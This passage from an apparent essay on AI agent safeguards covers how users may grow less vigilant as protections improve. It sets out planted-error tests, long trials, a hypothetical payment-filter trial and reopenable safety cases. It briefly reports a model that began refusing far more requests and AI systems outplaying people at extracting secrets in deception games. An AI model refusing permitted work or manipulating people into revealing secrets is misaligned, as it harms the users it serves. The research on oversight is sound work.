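| Harmful errors per 1,000 tasks | Not told about a safeguard | Told they have one |
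|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 10 | 16 |
| Safeguard | 5 | 8 |

The left column shows what the safeguard does when behaviour stays the same. The difference between the bottom two figures shows the effect of telling people about the safeguard. People in the top right corner are worst off, because they relax in response to protection they don't have. Misleading real customers like this would be wrong, so researchers should include that group only in simulations where nobody can lose anything, and explain the deception afterwards. The other three groups are enough to calculate the offset.

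Not telling people about a safeguard works better at first than later, because they may notice that the agent makes fewer mistakes. Researchers can check for this by comparing uninformed people with and without the safeguard. If catch rates fall only in the group with the safeguard, people in that group are probably responding to the agent's better record. If catch rates fall equally in both groups, familiarity is a more likely cause.

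### Planted errors

Researchers can plant errors in an AI's output and count how many of them users miss, whereas nobody knows how many real errors users miss. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, used a similar method. On five consecutive days, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot. At the end, an AI suggested unusual uses for a household item, some of them impossible, and the researchers counted how many impossible suggestions each person accepted. Participants believed that their bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers, although everyone received the full amount. People whose chatbot had tailored its advice to them accepted about as many impossible suggestions as the rest.

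Planted errors can change the behaviour they are meant to measure. If an agent makes an error in 1% of tasks, planting one more in every 100 tasks doubles the error rate that users see and gives them a reason to keep checking. It is better to plant very few errors for each of many users. About 385 planted errors per group are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 40%, and about 36 per group are enough to detect a fall from 50% to 20% with the same probability.

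The planted errors also have to resemble the agent's real ones. If they are more obvious, people will seem more vigilant than they are. People may also be more careful when they know they are being tested, as Anthropic's 1,053 testers may have been when they saw a planted dangerous command. And a catch rate doesn't measure whether people have moved to riskier work.

Running several sessions also lets researchers see whether people stay cautious after they notice an error. *You Cannot Optimize What You Cannot Measure* (Janaka, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a test for augmented-reality glasses that decide what to show their wearer. Researchers would deliberately introduce errors, such as a badly timed notification, and track trust over at least three sessions.

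### Studies that last weeks or months

A single session can give a misleading picture of long-term use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They made some versions act warm and seek a relationship with the user, and others act cold. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points.

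Over the same month, people became sadder about their conversations ending, and their sadness grew faster with the warmer versions. A one-session test would therefore have overstated the warm chatbots' appeal and understated how attached people became to them. Kirk and colleagues also gave 1,506 other people one conversation and surveyed them a month later, which helps separate the effect of repeated use from the effect of time.

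Long studies need comparison groups because familiarity alone changes how people see an AI. Akbulut and colleagues found that people rated the chatbot as more competent and useful over time, whether or not it tailored its advice. Without the ordinary chatbot for comparison, the researchers could have attributed the higher ratings to the tailoring. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week trial with 1,400 adults that included a group who used no AI in the study.

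Researchers should also record what people do, not just ask them about it. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, people whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations revealed more about themselves as the days passed, and the increase was faster than in the group with an ordinary chatbot. Participants' own ratings of how much they had revealed did not show this difference.

People drop out of long studies, which can distort the results, as it may have in Anthropic's figures on automatic approval. Akbulut and colleagues lost about 10% of their participants in five days, at similar rates in each group. *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists other practical difficulties, such as fixing bugs, updating software and keeping useful records without invading people's privacy.

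None of these trials tested whether people take more risks after a safety improvement.

Monitoring use after release can continue for years and covers people's real work. The UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, has analysed 177,000 tools for AI agents to see what tasks agents perform. A developer's records can show users raising spending limits or connecting an agent to their email, but not what users would have done without a new safeguard or whether they check the agent's work elsewhere. For example, a developer may see that the importer approved a payment but not that she phoned the supplier first.

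### A trial of one safeguard

No single method measures the offset and explains it, but a trial can combine them. Imagine a company whose agent pays invoices for small firms. It has built a filter to block payments that look wrong. It recruits 1,600 firms, tells them that their protections may differ during the study, and observes them for a month without changing anything. It then randomly assigns each firm to one of four groups for six months:

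- *No filter.* The agent works as before.
- *Quiet filter.* The agent has the filter, but the company doesn't announce it.
- *Announced filter.* The company explains what the filter catches and what it misses.
- *Announced filter with fixed limits.* Firms get the same explanation but can't raise the agent's payment limit or connect it to new accounts.

The company assigns whole firms rather than individual staff because colleagues would otherwise share information. The main outcome is the money lost to wrong payments, including losses to suppliers and customers. Researchers also plant one wrong invoice a month at each firm and cancel any payment before money moves. They record how many payments the agent makes, what limits firms set, which accounts firms connect and how long staff spend on reviews.

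Comparing the first and third groups shows how much an ordinary release would reduce losses. Running the filter over the first group's records gives the expected reduction, and comparing the two reductions gives the offset. The quiet group shows how much the announcement matters. If losses are lower with fixed limits than without them, part of the offset comes from firms giving the agent more access.

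Recording when staff change how much they check would help to distinguish risk compensation from complacency. A final test on simulated invoices, without the filter, could show whether staff had lost skill.

With 400 firms per group each making 30 payments a month, the trial would cover 72,000 payments per group. Suppose 0.5% of payments would cause harm if behaviour didn't change, but the actual rate is 0.8%. Detecting that difference would require roughly 11,000 payments per group, or several times that many if payments within a firm tend to go wrong together. The 400 planted invoices a month are about enough to detect a fall of ten percentage points in the share caught.

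The trial is too small to measure rare disasters. If both harm rates were a hundred times lower, each group would need over a million payments. Six months may also be too short for some firms to reorganise their staff around the agent. The company could continue the trial for another year with a small part of each group, if the firms without the filter agreed to wait for it.

### What evaluators should report

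Overall accuracy can rise while people become worse at catching errors. In the 1,000-task example, if users never reject correct work, the old agent and its users get 990 tasks right. The new agent and its less careful users get 992 right, even though the catch rate has fallen from 50% to 20%. Evaluators should therefore report separately how often people accept the AI's work when it is right and when it is wrong. The first figure matters because people can also be too suspicious, like the recruiters who overruled Dell'Acqua's better tool.

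Reports should also cover how tasks and access have changed. For a payment agent, this could include the share of firms that let it spend more than $500 without asking. Averages can hide the riskiest users. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) notes that the same change can affect a heavy user more, because that user's agent has accumulated more memories and skills. It proposes publishing an agent's pass rates on safety and privacy checks before and after a change, along with the difference. The separate rates are useful because a one-point fall from 99% to 98% doubles the failure rate.

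Evaluations should report harm to third parties separately. For example, a filter that wrongly blocks an invoice may cost the firm nothing but leave its supplier short of cash. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), which is about AI in scientific peer review, recommends accounting for the work a safeguard creates, the errors it introduces and who suffers from them, as well as how people change their behaviour in response.

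Finally, evaluators should report results for the heavier use they expect later. Nobody can predict that use exactly, but evaluators can calculate how much growth would cancel the safety gain. In the 1,000-task example, with a catch rate of 20%, harm returns to its old level when use grows by a quarter, to 1,250 tasks. Anyone can compare that figure with actual use after release.

### A safety case that can be reopened

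Some developers and regulators use safety cases to decide whether a system is ready for release. AISI uses the term for a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. That setting includes the users, so the argument should state what it assumes about them.

Suppose a company claims that a firm using its agent will suffer no more than 10 harmful errors a month. The claim could rest on these assumptions:

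- The agent makes an error in at most 1% of tasks.
- The firm gives it no more than 1,500 tasks a month.
- Staff catch at least a third of its errors.
- The agent can't make payments above $500.

At the limit, the agent makes 15 errors and staff catch 5 of them, which leaves 10. The safety case should also state which result would reopen it. For example, the company could promise to review the case if staff catch fewer than 40% of planted errors in any month. With 400 planted errors, the margin of error at 40% is about five points, so the true rate would probably still be above a third when the company had to act. Until it had a new argument, it could bring back permission prompts or stop firms from giving the agent more access.

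The company should choose the 40% before release, because it will have a commercial reason to explain away a bad result later. If accidents are rare and severe, waiting for them instead would be risky, since the first warning might be a disaster. The other assumptions need monitoring too. A firm that raises the payment limit is operating outside the conditions the safety case covers, even if its staff are just as vigilant as before.

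### What governments and companies do now

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has gone some way towards testing AI with real users. Its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three levels of testing: checking the model's claimed capabilities, having people attack it, and field testing, in which people use it as they might in real life. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot. Testers used the applications to plan meals or trips, or to learn about a television series without spoilers.

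After field testing, NIST (2025) asked testers whether they trusted the application, would make the meal or take the trip, and would use the application again. Experts labelled 508 conversations. The pilot rated risk from 0 to 10, and different kinds of testing sometimes gave widely different scores. One meal planner scored 6.3 when NIST sent it a fixed set of prompts and 2.8 in field testing, while a travel application scored 0.7 with fixed prompts and 2.4 in the field. Some of the difference arises because the field scores included testers' opinions as well as experts' labels.

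Each test session paired one person with one application, so the pilot recorded what people said they would do next, not how they behaved months later. NIST has since published two documents whose methods could accommodate repeated sessions and planted errors. A planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations appeared in its publication list in September 2026. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft open for comment until October, sets out a four-stage method that organisations can adapt to assess the real-world effects of their own systems.

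AISI has run much larger experiments. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes randomised trials with almost 100,000 people and calls such trials the gold standard for measuring AI's influence on behaviour. About 16,000 of them played games of deception with AI systems, which were better than humans at extracting secrets. AISI also commissioned RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a trial measuring how much AI helps less skilled attackers, in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. AISI's *AI and the future of work* describes a pilot study of how much AI speeds up common work tasks.

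These programmes could study how people's behaviour changes, but so far they have mostly tested what AI can do to people or for them. A trial that improved a safeguard halfway through and tracked the precautions people took would need participants and skills similar to those the programmes already use.

AI companies have the best data on use. The system cards they publish with new models mostly describe the model's performance in tests before release. Anthropic published its evidence about Claude Code users separately. Companies could add a usage section to each system card and update the same few figures, such as the share of planted errors that users catch and the share of users who have given the agent access to money, so that readers could see a trend over several models.

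### Cost, privacy and delay

Trials with people are expensive. Paskov and colleagues interviewed people who had worked on such studies, which ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000. The median was 110, which is too few to detect small changes in behaviour. A rollout to existing customers is cheaper because they already use the product. Companies could also reserve full trials for safeguards that replace human checks or let people give an AI much more access. Some interviewees suggested testing a study's design on AI agents first, though agents may behave differently from people and are unlikely to get bored in the same way.

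Companies may also dislike what they find. Only one of the 16 experts worked for an AI company, and three of the 16 studies they discussed were expected to stay private for commercial or security reasons. Regulators could require a company to register a trial before it starts, so that it can't quietly drop a bad result.

Monitoring can invade privacy, especially when an agent reads email or handles money. For many purposes, though, the developer needs only counts. It can record that a firm raised its payment limit without recording whom the firm paid. Planted errors also reveal which employees missed them. If employers could see those results, they might punish people, and staff would behave differently during the study, so researchers should give employers only group figures.

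A more serious objection is that AI can change a lot in six months. One interviewee said that a model had begun refusing many more requests while the team was still planning its experiment, and the earlier version was no longer available. Several experts proposed that developers keep fixed versions available for researchers, which they could do. But in a long trial of a real product, firms would fall behind if they had to use an old model. Updating every group at the same time is usually better because it keeps the groups comparable, although the trial then measures the safeguard's effect in a changing product.

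The company may replace the model several times before the trial ends. Some findings will still be useful, such as whether users raise spending limits after hearing about a filter. But the Lucas critique applies to these findings too, because an offset measured with one safeguard may not hold for a much better one. Companies therefore need to repeat the measurements, which is easier if they keep small random groups on a delayed schedule. They should also keep comparing results with the original baseline, as health services should after successive cuts to mammogram reading.

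The hardest objection to delaying a safeguard for some groups is that people who need protection may go without it. A delay is easier to justify when nobody knows whether the safeguard will reduce harm overall, and when everyone gets it in the end, as in the PROUD trial of PrEP. The company should end the delay early if serious losses are clearly lower with the safeguard. If the benefit is clear from the start, for example because a filter reliably stops agents from deleting customer databases, everyone should have it immediately. The company can then randomly vary how it describes the filter and how soon users may give the agent more access. That wouldn't measure the filter's full effect, but it would show whether expanding access more slowly preserves more of the safety gain.
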